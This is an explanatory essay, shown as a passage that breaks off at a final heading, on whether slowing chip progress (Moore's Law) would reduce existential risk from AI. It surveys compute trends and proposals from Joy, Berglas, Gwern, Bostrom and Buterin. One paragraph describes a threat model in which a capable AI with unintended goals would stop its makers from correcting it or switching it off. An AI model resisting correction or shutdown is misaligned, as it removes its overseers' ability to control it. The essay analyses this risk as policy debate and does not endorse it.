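# Would slowing Moore's Law reduce existential risk from AI, or drive research underground?

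## What is Moore's Law, and what does it have to do with danger from AI?

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are tiny electrical switches, and a modern chip computes by flipping billions of them. For decades, computing became cheaper as transistor counts rose, and the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems need enormous amounts of computing. Some people who fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity have therefore proposed slowing or stopping improvements in chips. Critics answer that the work would continue in secret, beyond regulators' reach, and that slower chips would also hold back research that protects people. People use the name "Moore's Law" for at least three trends that no longer move together, so judging the proposal requires knowing which one is meant.

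Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, published the observation behind Moore's Law in 1965. Chips then held about 60 components, and the number had been doubling every year, according to a history in Semiconductor Digest. Moore predicted 65,000 components within a decade, close to the 61,000 that ten more doublings would give. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, according to the Wikipedia article *Moore's law*. At that pace, the number grows 32-fold in ten years instead of 1,024-fold.

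Moore's Law is an industry forecast, not a law of nature. Chip companies plan by it and set their research targets to meet it, so the trend depends on people continuing to pay for it. The essayist Gwern argues in *Slowing Moore's Law* that the trend's long record is weak evidence that it is robust, because governments have subsidised chip research and nobody has ever seriously tried to slow it down.

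### Density, cost and price-performance

Strictly speaking, Moore's Law describes transistor scaling, the shrinking of transistors so that more fit on a chip. Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, brought a process called N3E into volume production at the end of 2023 and its successor, N2, in 2025. N2 fits 1.15 times as many transistors into the same area as N3E on a typical mix of circuits, according to figures Tom's Hardware compiled from the company's announcements. Under Moore's Law, the number would double every two years. At 15% every two years, doubling takes about ten years.

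The next steps look similar. TSMC plans a process named A14 for 2028 that fits a little over 20% more logic, the circuits that do the calculating, into the same area as N2. For 2029 it has announced a variant, A13, that adds another 6% (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*, 2026).

Moore himself cared at least as much about cost. In the passage of his 1965 paper that EmbeddedRelated reproduces, he reasoned that adding components to a piece of silicon lowers the cost of each one, until the chip becomes so complicated that too many copies come out faulty. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number of components in between. That number was about 50 when he wrote, and he expected it to rise quickly while the cost of each component fell.

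Milind Shah of Google found that the cost per transistor has not fallen since the "28-nanometre" generation of about 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Hutcheson (2025), an industry analyst who had championed Moore's Law for forty years, writes in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that this is because the cost of a given area of silicon now rises faster than the number of transistors manufacturers can fit on it.

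Press reports of TSMC's prices fit his account. In *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, Sims relays a price of $30,000 for an N2 wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts many chips. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* puts a wafer of the previous generation at $18,000 to $20,000. At these prices, a buyer would pay 50% to 67% more for 15% more transistors, or roughly 30% to 45% more per transistor. Neither price comes from TSMC, and both include the seller's profit, so the calculation is a better guide to whether transistors cost more than to how much more.

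For anyone who trains AI systems, price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys, matters more than either. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that it grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculated this by dividing the total peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. In earlier data on the chips that researchers use for machine learning, it had found a doubling time of 2.07 years.

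Price-performance barely moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from the American company Nvidia. The series is based on specification sheets, which list higher performance than chips achieve on real workloads. It also stops at the end of 2025, and the next generation may be worse value for money. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, guesses that Nvidia's Rubin chips could cost close to five times as much as Blackwell for each watt of power they draw, because Nvidia tends to price its chips by their value to the buyer. This is one expert's estimate, but it shows how a chip can be faster without improving price-performance.

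### Where the gains in AI chips come from

Transistors have stopped getting cheaper, but computation on AI chips has still been getting cheaper by about a third each year, mostly because of how designers use the transistors.

In 2023, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a much-repeated breakdown of how a single Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip on which most AI systems run) had become about 1,000 times faster at running trained AI models over ten years. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, lists the factors from Dally's talk, which multiply to 1,000: 16 from simpler number formats, 12.5 from more complex instructions, 2 from skipping zeros, and 2.5 from smaller transistors. By this accounting, the chip would have become 400 times faster even if transistors had not shrunk.

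In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally (2026) explained how the factors work. To multiply two numbers, a circuit must combine every binary digit of one with every digit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the energy to about a quarter. Neural networks tolerate short numbers well. Fetching and decoding one instruction uses about 30 picojoules, while the simple arithmetic it triggers uses about 1.5. Nvidia's engineers reduced this overhead to around a fifth of the total by introducing instructions that trigger 128 operations at once. A trained network also contains many zeros, and a chip that skips them does twice the useful work for the same energy.

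By 2026 Dally put the gain at 5,000-fold over twelve years, with only a factor of 3 coming from the manufacturing process. He admitted that "we kind of cheated a little bit" by joining two large pieces of silicon and counting them as one GPU, which accounted for part of the increase.

These breakdowns overstate the contribution of design and understate that of transistor scaling. *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design* (Dally, 2023) starts with a 2012 chip that performed 3.94 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and ends with Nvidia's H100, which performs 4,000 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit operation takes less work than a 32-bit one. Weighting each operation by the length of its numbers, as Epoch AI does, reduces the thousandfold gain to about 250-fold.

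Dally also said in 2026 that he credits the manufacturing process only with its effect on performance per watt. But smaller transistors also made room on the chip for the circuits that carry out the complex instructions. The analyst Tony Huang instead measures computing power in a given area of silicon, and estimates an 80-fold gain between the 28-nanometre generation and TSMC's coming A16 process, as I-Connect007 reports. Advanced packaging, which joins several chips so closely that they work as one, raises his estimate to 320-fold. Dally's 2.5 is therefore a low estimate of what shrinking contributed, and it describes a decade that is over. Number formats have since come down to 4 bits, so they can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit. Dally still expects more gains from them, and according to NUS (2026), the university that hosted the lecture, he sees architecture supplying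 a growing share of the gains.

Packaging and memory account for much of the rest. A processor sits idle when data reach it too slowly, and Asterisk magazine found around 2023 that memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in twenty years while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. Manufacturers respond by stacking memory chips and placing them right beside the processor. Nvidia's Vera Rubin combines two large computing chips with eight memory stacks, and TSMC says that by 2028 it will be able to combine ten such chips with twenty stacks, according to a news report copied on SemiWiki. In the same report Hutcheson, who had said six months earlier that Moore's Law was dead, describes it as moving from the single chip to the package.

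### Fabs and Rock's law

Better number formats and packaging still need silicon chips, which are made in factories called fabs. A fab's machines shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a coated wafer, and chemicals then etch away what the light missed. The fab repeats this for each layer, in rooms where a speck of dust can ruin a chip.

Finer patterns require light of shorter wavelength, more steps and more precise machines, which make fabs more expensive. Moore noticed this and named the trend Rock's law, after Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board. The law holds that the cost of a fab doubles every four years, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025) explains. Gwern puts the cost of a fab in 1998 at about $1.5 billion. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that enough N2 capacity to process 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion to $30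 billion today.

If Rock's law had held exactly, the 1998 price would have grown past $190 billion by now. The two figures imply a doubling every six or seven years instead, though they may not describe plants of equal size. Manufacturers are still under cost pressure, however. At the last major transition they could reuse 60% to 70% of their equipment, by the same estimate, but the redesigned transistors of the newest processes make much of the old machinery useless. Few companies can afford to keep up, which is why people who want to regulate computing look at fabs early on.

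### Why compute matters to AI

Compute is the computation that a developer uses to train or run an AI system. It is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A neural network consists of billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts the numbers to bring the next output a little closer. A larger network needs more arithmetic for each example and also needs more examples, so the total compute rises steeply with size.

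Developers pay for more compute because it improves models predictably. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. According to Asterisk, ten times the compute reduces this error by about 11%. Small reductions in error have accompanied large changes in what models can do. GPT-2, released in 2019, lapsed into repetition after about a paragraph, while GPT-3, trained with vastly more compute, could stay on its subject.

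Asterisk writes the compute of a training run as a product:

compute = training time × number of processors × peak speed of each × share of the time they are busy

A training run can last only so many months, and engineers can reduce processors' idle time only so far. Further growth in compute has to come from using more processors or faster ones. For a developer with a fixed budget, price-performance determines how much total processing speed the developer can buy. If price-performance grows by 49% a year, the same money buys about seven times as much compute after five years.

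Dally says the present AI boom had to wait for faster hardware. It began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose methods dated from the 1980s. Large collections of images existed by the late 2000s, but computers had been too slow to train such a network on them. Two Nvidia GPUs did it in about two weeks. Dally works for Nvidia, so one may discount his account somewhat, but the gap of some thirty years between the algorithms and AlexNet supports it.

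His own numbers also show the limits of a policy aimed at chips alone. Between 2012 and about 2024, the compute that went into a leading model grew some 10 million-fold. Faster GPUs supplied a factor of 5,000. The remaining factor of 2,000 came from running thousands of GPUs side by side, which takes money but no advance in chip-making. Developers can also improve their algorithms to reach a given AI capability with less compute, without new hardware. How many years a halt in chip progress would delay AI depends on how far more GPUs and better algorithms could make up for it.

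More compute can add to the danger from AI by making systems more capable. Some researchers think advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A system's aims come from training rather than from code that developers write line by line, and nobody can yet inspect a large network and confirm what it will pursue. If a system could plan better than people and pursued a goal its makers had not intended, it would have reason to keep them from correcting it or switching it off, because either would stop it from reaching that goal. A system with enough skill might succeed in preventing them.

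Researchers who reject this conclusion dispute different steps in the argument. Some doubt that current methods will lead to such systems. Others see no reason why more capable systems would seek control, or expect the first failures to occur in systems weak enough for people to fix. The case for slowing chip progress holds only if concerns about AI danger are at least plausible and dangerous capability depends on compute.

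### Four restrictions under one name

"Slowing Moore's Law" can mean stopping chip research. Fabs would keep making existing designs, and the world's stock of chips would keep growing. Gwern expects that manufacturers would cut the cost of existing processes somewhat further and then reach a limit. Prices might fall a fair way before reaching that limit, because Nvidia has a high margin that it could cut. A ban that covered only transistor scaling would still allow improvements in number formats, instructions and packaging, which by Dally's accounting supplied most of the past gains.

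A government could also limit chip production without restricting research. Chip designs would keep improving, but buyers would compete for a fixed number of chips. Progress would probably suffer too, because manufacturers learn by producing in quantity. Gwern argues that without large fabs, new knowledge would be "sterile", since every chip would come from a small, expensive batch.

The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. According to Epoch AI's data, the H20 delivers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, yet customers spent more than $4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025. Restricting who may buy chips shifts compute from some buyers to others. It doesn't necessarily reduce the total or slow chip technology, and developers who can still buy the advanced chips may be unaffected.

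Limits on use apply after chips are made. A law could forbid training runs above a certain number of FLOPs, or require a licence for them, while still allowing the same chips to be used for weather forecasting and film rendering. Moore's Law could then continue at full speed. But the regulator would have to know what is running inside each data centre, whereas a cap on production requires only counting the chips that leave the fabs.

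## Who has proposed slowing chip progress, and what exactly did they propose?

Only a few people in this debate have asked for slower chip progress, but the wish to give up dangerous machines is much older than the chip. The Victorian writer Samuel Butler wanted "war to the death" on machines because he thought they would otherwise destroy humanity. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in their survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, call this possibly the earliest proposal for dealing with the danger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of fields.

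### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy updated Butler's idea for the age of Moore's Law. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had helped design three processor architectures. He had expected chips to stop improving around 2010, when transistors would reach physical limits. Then, in 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits built from individual molecules had become practical.

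Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, concluded that Moore's Law could hold for another thirty years. He wrote that by 2030 people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That gain requires twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. He thought machines that powerful would make an intelligent robot possible, and that such a robot could soon make improved copies of itself.

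Joy worried about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). All three could produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could keep spreading. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and biological and chemical weapons had generally required large programmes. Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would allow small groups to cause mass destruction. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more.

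Joy rejected two other responses. He argued that colonising space would leave most people behind, and that the same problems might follow the colonists. Defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system against runaway nanotechnology, could malfunction and attack the living world they were meant to protect. He settled on relinquishment, deliberately giving up the development of a technology judged too dangerous.

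He wanted to restrict "certain kinds of knowledge", but he didn't list them or set a time limit. He thought humanity would first have to agree on where it wanted to go. His models were the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, and the earlier American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Inspectors would check compliance online and at physical sites, on a scale never tried before. Scientists would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

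He used Moore's Law to predict when the danger would arrive, but he did not ask anyone to stop improving chips. He admitted that his own work on computers made him uncomfortable, and wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that it made the world less safe.

Joy also saw why his proposal would be hard to enforce. Unlike uranium, which has to be mined and refined, ideas can be copied freely. Verifying a ban would also be difficult, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from the ordinary commercial work that companies were doing on all three technologies. Most later writers rejected such a broad ban, though the inventor Ray Kurzweil was willing to accept narrower ones.

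### Berglas's moratorium on faster chips

If ideas are too easy to copy, a regulator could look for a part of the technology that is harder to copy. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, Berglas (2008) argued that a computer about as good as people at programming could program a copy of itself, and that its intelligence would then rise exponentially. He thought a sufficiently powerful AI would probably destroy humanity. He revised the paper until at least January 2012.

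Berglas proposed making it illegal to build faster chips, to "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power". In a passage that Gwern quotes, he argued that hardware is easier to control than software. Once AI is nearly within reach, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could take the last step, and no government could watch every such team. Making a faster chip can't be done in a garage, because it takes large investments, extremely precise machinery and teams of specialists in everything from pure silicon to logic design.

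Berglas took the idea from the control of nuclear fuel. Making a bomb is relatively easy for someone who already has enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but making the fuel is very hard, so governments control the fuel. He also anticipated the objection that faster computers have many benefits, and compared them to a safe, affordable car that ran on plutonium. Society would refuse such a car, he argued, because nobody would want plutonium scattered all over the place.

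The comparison has a weakness: plutonium was scarce from the start, while by 2008 powerful chips were in offices and homes everywhere, and a ban on faster ones would have left them there. Berglas seems to have seen this problem. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he expected computers as powerful as the human brain in the very near future, so he wanted to make new processors weaker than existing ones and destroy the existing ones. This is far more drastic than a freeze, because it would mean confiscating property from a large part of the world's population.

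Much of the growth in AI compute after 2012 came from running thousands of GPUs in parallel, and a limit on the speed of each chip would not have stopped developers from doing that. To restrict the computing power available for AI, a government would have to limit how many chips companies make or how many they can use together.

Berglas later gave up on the idea, telling Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI from being created. They report this in a footnote without his reasons, so his change of mind is weak evidence against the original argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy are also sceptical, because in their view no society has ever permanently given up a general-purpose technology comparable to AGI, and they see no theoretical reason to expect that one would. But they generally support regulating AI research, because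 they consider an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes.

### Gwern's essay on regulating fabs

Gwern wrote *Slowing Moore's Law* in 2012 and discovered Berglas's proposal only afterwards. People often mention the two together, but Gwern, unlike Berglas, was mainly concerned with brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in detail and running the copy on a computer.

Gwern starts from two routes to machines that surpass people, brain emulation and AI that programmers build from scratch. Emulation is mostly an engineering problem, but it needs enormous computing power. The estimates he cites run from 10^18 operations a second, if modelling groups of neurons is enough, to 10^43, if the computer must simulate the random behaviour of single molecules. On the trends of the time, the fastest supercomputers would reach the lower figure by 2019 and the higher one by 2111.

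AI built from scratch might need as much computing power as brain emulation, or far less if programmers found algorithms more efficient than the brain's. Slower chips would therefore hold back emulation more than AI, making emulation less likely to come first. Slower progress in software would make emulation more likely to come first, and slowing both chips and software might only delay both technologies. In this essay, the purpose of slowing Moore's Law is to change which of the two technologies arrives first.

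By the essay's reasoning, slower chips raise the chance that AI built from scratch arrives first, so the essay is an awkward source for anyone who mainly fears that kind of AI. The contrast between the two routes has weakened since 2012, though, because the systems developers have built depend on huge amounts of compute. Slower chips would now hold back both routes.

Emulation is also not clearly the worse of the two. Gwern notes that many people consider emulated minds potentially untrustworthy and even an existential risk, but he calls the question contentious. One worry, which Sotala and Yampolskiy take from the economist Robin Hanson, is that employers would make many copies of the emulated workers who suited them best, and that after enough rounds of copying, the population might no longer value what people value now. Even so, Sotala and Yampolskiy rank emulation as the most promising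 way of enhancing human abilities to keep up with AI. A team of emulated researchers running much faster than ordinary people could have much more time to work on safety. Anyone who finds this argument convincing has a reason to want faster chips.

The rest of the essay considers whether regulation could work. Gwern first argues that changes in Moore's Law affect which kinds of software people can create, including AI. He then argues that everything else depends on chips from a small number of fabs. Fewer than 14 companies accounted for most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty manufacturers had been able to make chips at the older 130-nanometre generation, but only five could make them at the 22- and 20-nanometre generation, which was new in 2012. He compares the industry to a bow tie, because materials, machines and skills from many places come together in a few fabs, whose chips then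 go to countless uses. A regulator who controlled those fabs would control the supply of chips.

Gwern argues that if regulation pushed manufacturers to build smaller fabs in more places, it would still slow chip development as the regulator intended. Fabs are concentrated because manufacturers learn by producing in quantity and a leading-edge fab has to sell to the whole world to pay for itself. Regulation can't change that, so spreading production over many small plants would make chips more expensive and slow their development. For similar reasons, he doubts that anyone could run a leading-edge fab in secret.

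Gwern has in mind a regulator with worldwide authority, such as the United Nations Security Council. It could withhold research subsidies, impose rules on the industry, or punish violations with anything from fines to military force, although he is almost certain that no state will ever attack fabs to delay AI. He doesn't say how long the restriction would last.

Nor does he say that anyone should impose it, and he lists serious harms it could do. Regulation would probably keep the price of processing power from falling below a certain level, which would hurt makers of cheap, low-power devices and buyers in poor countries. Slower economic growth also causes deaths. Justifying these harms would require a very solid argument that one technology ought to come before the other, which Gwern calls "a case I cannot make nor will make here". He assumes for the sake of argument that someone has made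 it and turns to feasibility, which he considers the easier question.

His answer to the easier question depends heavily on politics. An architect of China's Loongson processors had projected that they would catch up with Intel's by about 2031. If brain emulation became feasible in the 2040s, the most important fabs might by then be in China, and Gwern thought China was very unlikely to agree to slow them down. The Chinese government depends on economic growth for its legitimacy, and large chip companies could defend their interests. He also expected China to see such an agreement as unfair, since Western countries had developed without one. He was projecting from the China of 2012 and expected many of these attitudes to change before 2040. But if he was right about those attitudes, having only a few fabs to regulate would not help much, because the governments that control them would not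 act together.

### Bostrom on faster hardware

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended what he called differential technological progress, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he considered whether faster hardware should be slowed or sped up, a question Gwern had set aside.

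*Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to the book, gives reasons to think that faster hardware increases the danger. The main one is overhang, meaning computing power that is already available when the software to use it arrives. If programmers discover how to build AGI while hardware is scarce, they can run only a few copies, slowly. If they make the same discovery after another twenty years of cheaper chips, they could run thousands or millions of copies, perhaps thinking much faster than people. The jump in capability would be larger and more sudden, and people would have less time to respond.

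Abundant hardware would also make it harder to limit how much of it an AI could access. And it would let small projects compete with large ones. Small projects are less likely to be careful, and there would be more of them to monitor.

There are also arguments for faster hardware. A sudden jump makes it more likely that a single power can settle the world's most important decisions, and such a power could end dangerous competition. Faster hardware also made possible tools such as the internet, which has helped the study of AI risk, although present computers may already be good enough for that. On balance, the guide opposes faster hardware "on the impersonal perspective", which counts the good of everyone who might ever live. People alive today might judge differently, since some of them will die before advanced AI could help them.

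The strength of the overhang argument depends on whether the software for AGI arrives separately from the hardware. Sotala and Yampolskiy show how uncertain it was whether hardware already matched the brain. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer could perform about 10^16 operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10^14, and Bostrom 10^17. By these estimates, the supercomputer could have matched a hundred brains or a tenth of one, and the two kinds of operation are hard to compare anyway. The argument also assumes that developers can discover the right software without much hardware. But today they train each new system with vast amounts of compute, so they tend to use up hardware as it becomes available, leaving less for a sudden jump.

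Bostrom's reasons favor slower chip progress, but they don't establish how fast a government should let chips improve. They are as consistent with a modest slowdown, such as one from ending research subsidies, as with a ban.

### Cuts and halts proposed since 2025

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested that the world should be able to cut its available compute by 90% to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to gain time to prepare. He preferred to make people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause, and would turn to the cut only if liability proved too weak.

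At the 49% annual growth in price-performance that Epoch AI measured, a developer with a fixed budget would need about six years to make up for a 90% cut in compute and about twelve to make up for a 99% cut. The world's total stock of compute grows faster because spending on it grows too, so such a cut would set the total back by fewer years. It would still be a much sharper restriction than a halt to chip research, which would leave every existing chip running.

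Buterin also described how the cut might work. Manufacturers would build a secure component into industrial AI chips but not consumer hardware. The chips would keep running only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each signed a weekly approval. The same approval would apply to every chip, so the bodies could not keep one country's chips running while switching off another's. The plan would not slow Moore's Law. It would require manufacturers to install the component years before anybody needed it, and chips made before then would not have it.

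The closest successor to Berglas's moratorium, proposed in early 2026, would halt all production and sale of new AI chips intended for training clusters in data centres. Governments would enforce it through agreements with chip manufacturers and export controls on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Existing chips would stay in service. The halt would last until people could explain why it was safe to resume. Production would then restart in small steps, to avoid suddenly combining better algorithms with a large supply of new hardware.

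The argument for slowing chip progress starts from the premise that AI is dangerous. Models that anyone can download trail the best private ones by about three months on one of Epoch AI's measures and about fifteen on another. On this view, people with fewer scruples will soon match the leading companies' capabilities, however careful those companies are. Software is hard to detect and easy to copy, but a leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build, so inspectors could verify a halt even between rivals such as the United States and China.

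Another part of the argument is that governments need to act soon, because the economy depends more on AI investment every year and stopping later would do more damage. A halt in 2026 would already have cost trillions of dollars and probably caused a recession. This may be right about investors, but a halt could become more popular with the public as AI spreads, because people worry about jobs and wages.

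The halt covers only AI chips for data centres. Fabs could keep making phone and laptop processors with ever smaller transistors, but they use the same lithography machines for all of these chips. Export controls strict enough to stop AI chips could hold back the rest of the industry, and with it Moore's Law in the strict sense. If the controls were loose enough to spare phones, fabs would still have the equipment to make AI chips, and inspectors would have to check what each fab was producing.

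Other proposals would not restrict chip manufacturing. The American senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on data centres to protect jobs, mental health and children as well as human survival. This would limit where companies can install chips in the United States, but they could build elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction, has drafted an international agreement that would limit training runs and require supervision of large collections of chips.

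### The politics of slowing AI in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it moves, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment.

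Amodei's three steps concern how quickly companies develop and release AI systems, and none of them limits chip production. A company could follow all three while buying every new generation of hardware. If the coordination later broke down, that company would have more compute than it had at the start.

The White House opposes even this kind of slowdown. President Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors with the heads of six technology companies, including Nvidia, whose business depends on selling faster chips.

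## How much would slower chips delay dangerous AI?

To estimate how long a freeze on chip progress would delay dangerous AI, one can use a measure called effective compute, which combines better chips with more chips and better algorithms. *AI accelerating AI progress*, a set of slides for a talk at Anthropic, attributes its growth to "more spending, cheaper compute, better algorithms". As a formula:

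effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

The actual compute used in a training run equals spending multiplied by price-performance. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If a developer gets ten times as much compute, and its algorithms now need only a third as much to reach the same capability, its effective compute grows thirtyfold.

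### What a freeze on price-performance would add

The three factors multiply, so the logarithms of their yearly growth rates add:

log(growth in effective compute) = log(growth in spending) + log(growth in price-performance) + log(growth in algorithmic efficiency)

If price-performance supplies a share *s* of this sum, freezing it stretches a wait of *T* years to *T* / (1 − *s*) years.

Suppose that training compute grows 5-fold a year, with better chip price-performance contributing a factor of 1.4, and that algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. Price-performance accounts for about 12% of that growth on a log scale, so freezing it would lengthen a three-year wait to about 3.4 years.

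The factor of 1.4 matches Epoch AI's earlier finding that price-performance doubled about every two years. Chips matter slightly more in newer data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still puts growth in training compute at 5-fold a year, but puts growth in price-performance at 1.49-fold. The share due to price-performance rises to 15%, and the three-year wait becomes 3.5 years, or 3.4 to 3.7 years across Epoch AI's 90% interval for price-performance. By this calculation, a complete freeze adds about six months to every three years.

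Six months of delay is probably too high an estimate for a ban on chip research, because manufacturers would keep selling designs they had already finished. It is certainly too high for a ban on transistor scaling alone. Dally estimates that smaller transistors contributed a factor of 2.5 to a thousandfold gain in chip speed, or 13% of the gain on a log scale. If the same fraction applied to price-performance, freezing only transistors would add about three weeks to the three years. Dally's estimate is low, but even a fraction several times larger would add only a few months.

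### What happens when spending slows

Better chips contribute so little in this example because spending has grown so fast. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training a frontier model has risen 3.5-fold a year. Spending can't keep growing at that rate for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

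The leading developers have also been growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15% to 20% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's. To keep their compute growing 4-fold a year, investors would have to more than double their spending every year, even if chips kept improving.

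The table shows how long developers would take, at different rates of spending growth, to reach a level of effective compute that is three years away on present trends. In all three rows, algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year unless it is frozen. In the middle row, compute grows 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast worldwide sales of new computing power are growing, according to Epoch AI.

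| Growth in spending per year | Wait if chips keep improving | Wait if price-performance is frozen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold (present trend) | 3.0 years | 3.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 1.7-fold (in line with world chip sales) | 4.0 years | 5.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 1.1-fold (near standstill) | 5.1 years | 6.8 years | 1.7 years |

In the last row, price-performance accounts for 25% of the growth in effective compute, or 22% with the older factor of 1.4. A freeze would therefore cause the longest delay if investors had already stopped raising their spending. But the slowdown in spending would cause a longer delay than the freeze, two years compared with 1.7.

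The formula also treats the three factors as independent, but a freeze might change spending. Some buyers would lose interest in chips that no longer improved. Others might buy more because their chips would not become obsolete. Nobody has tried a freeze, so there is no direct evidence of which effect would be larger.

A 2023 forecast shows how easily people overrate a hardware limit. Asterisk calculated that if memory bandwidth, which had improved far more slowly than arithmetic speed, became the limit on training, the compute of the largest models could grow no more than 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. It said this would mean "getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI had released a model called GPT-5 by September 2025.

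According to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, and had applied it to a smaller model. GPT-5 is therefore an example of how developers can make progress without a larger training run. Even so, Epoch AI finds that training compute is still growing 5-fold a year.

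### How fast do algorithms improve?

The 3-fold figure for algorithms comes from a 2024 study that Ho describes in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Using models from 2012 to 2023, the study estimates how much less compute developers needed each year, in the initial training on text, to reach the same performance. Ho concludes that better algorithms contributed less than more compute did over that period. The uncertainty is wide, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year.

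*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimates that the required compute halves about every eight months, which is just under 3-fold a year. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4-fold. The third estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracked what users pay to run models that reach a given score on standard tests. That price fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, or about 3-fold after the researchers removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

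The agreement among these three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI measured the cost of training a model, *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running one, and Amodei was guessing, though he could see unpublished work at his own company.

Estimates based on recent models are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. It estimates a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Unlike the 2024 study, it includes gains from post-training.

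*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method, comparing individual models with later ones that matched them using less compute. The gains ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold a year. The researchers had few models to compare and call the method "quite unreliable".

MIRI's title refers to "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly developers learn to do with less compute what someone has already done. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which seemed to match OpenAI's o1 within months, using less training compute. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and can sometimes train on the leader's outputs. The first developer of a dangerous system would have neither advantage. A rate of 60-fold a year is therefore probably too high for estimating when the first such system will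 arrive, though it may be a better guide to how soon others could build a second one.

If spending continues on its present trend, a freeze on price-performance would lengthen a three-year wait by about three to eight months, depending on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The wait would become 3.6 years if algorithms improve 2-fold a year, 3.4 at 6-fold, 3.3 at 16-fold and 3.2 at 60-fold. The rate of algorithmic progress would matter more if spending grew only 1.1-fold a year. A three-year wait would then become 4.5 years at the lowest rate and 3.3 at the highest.

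### Do better algorithms depend on more compute?

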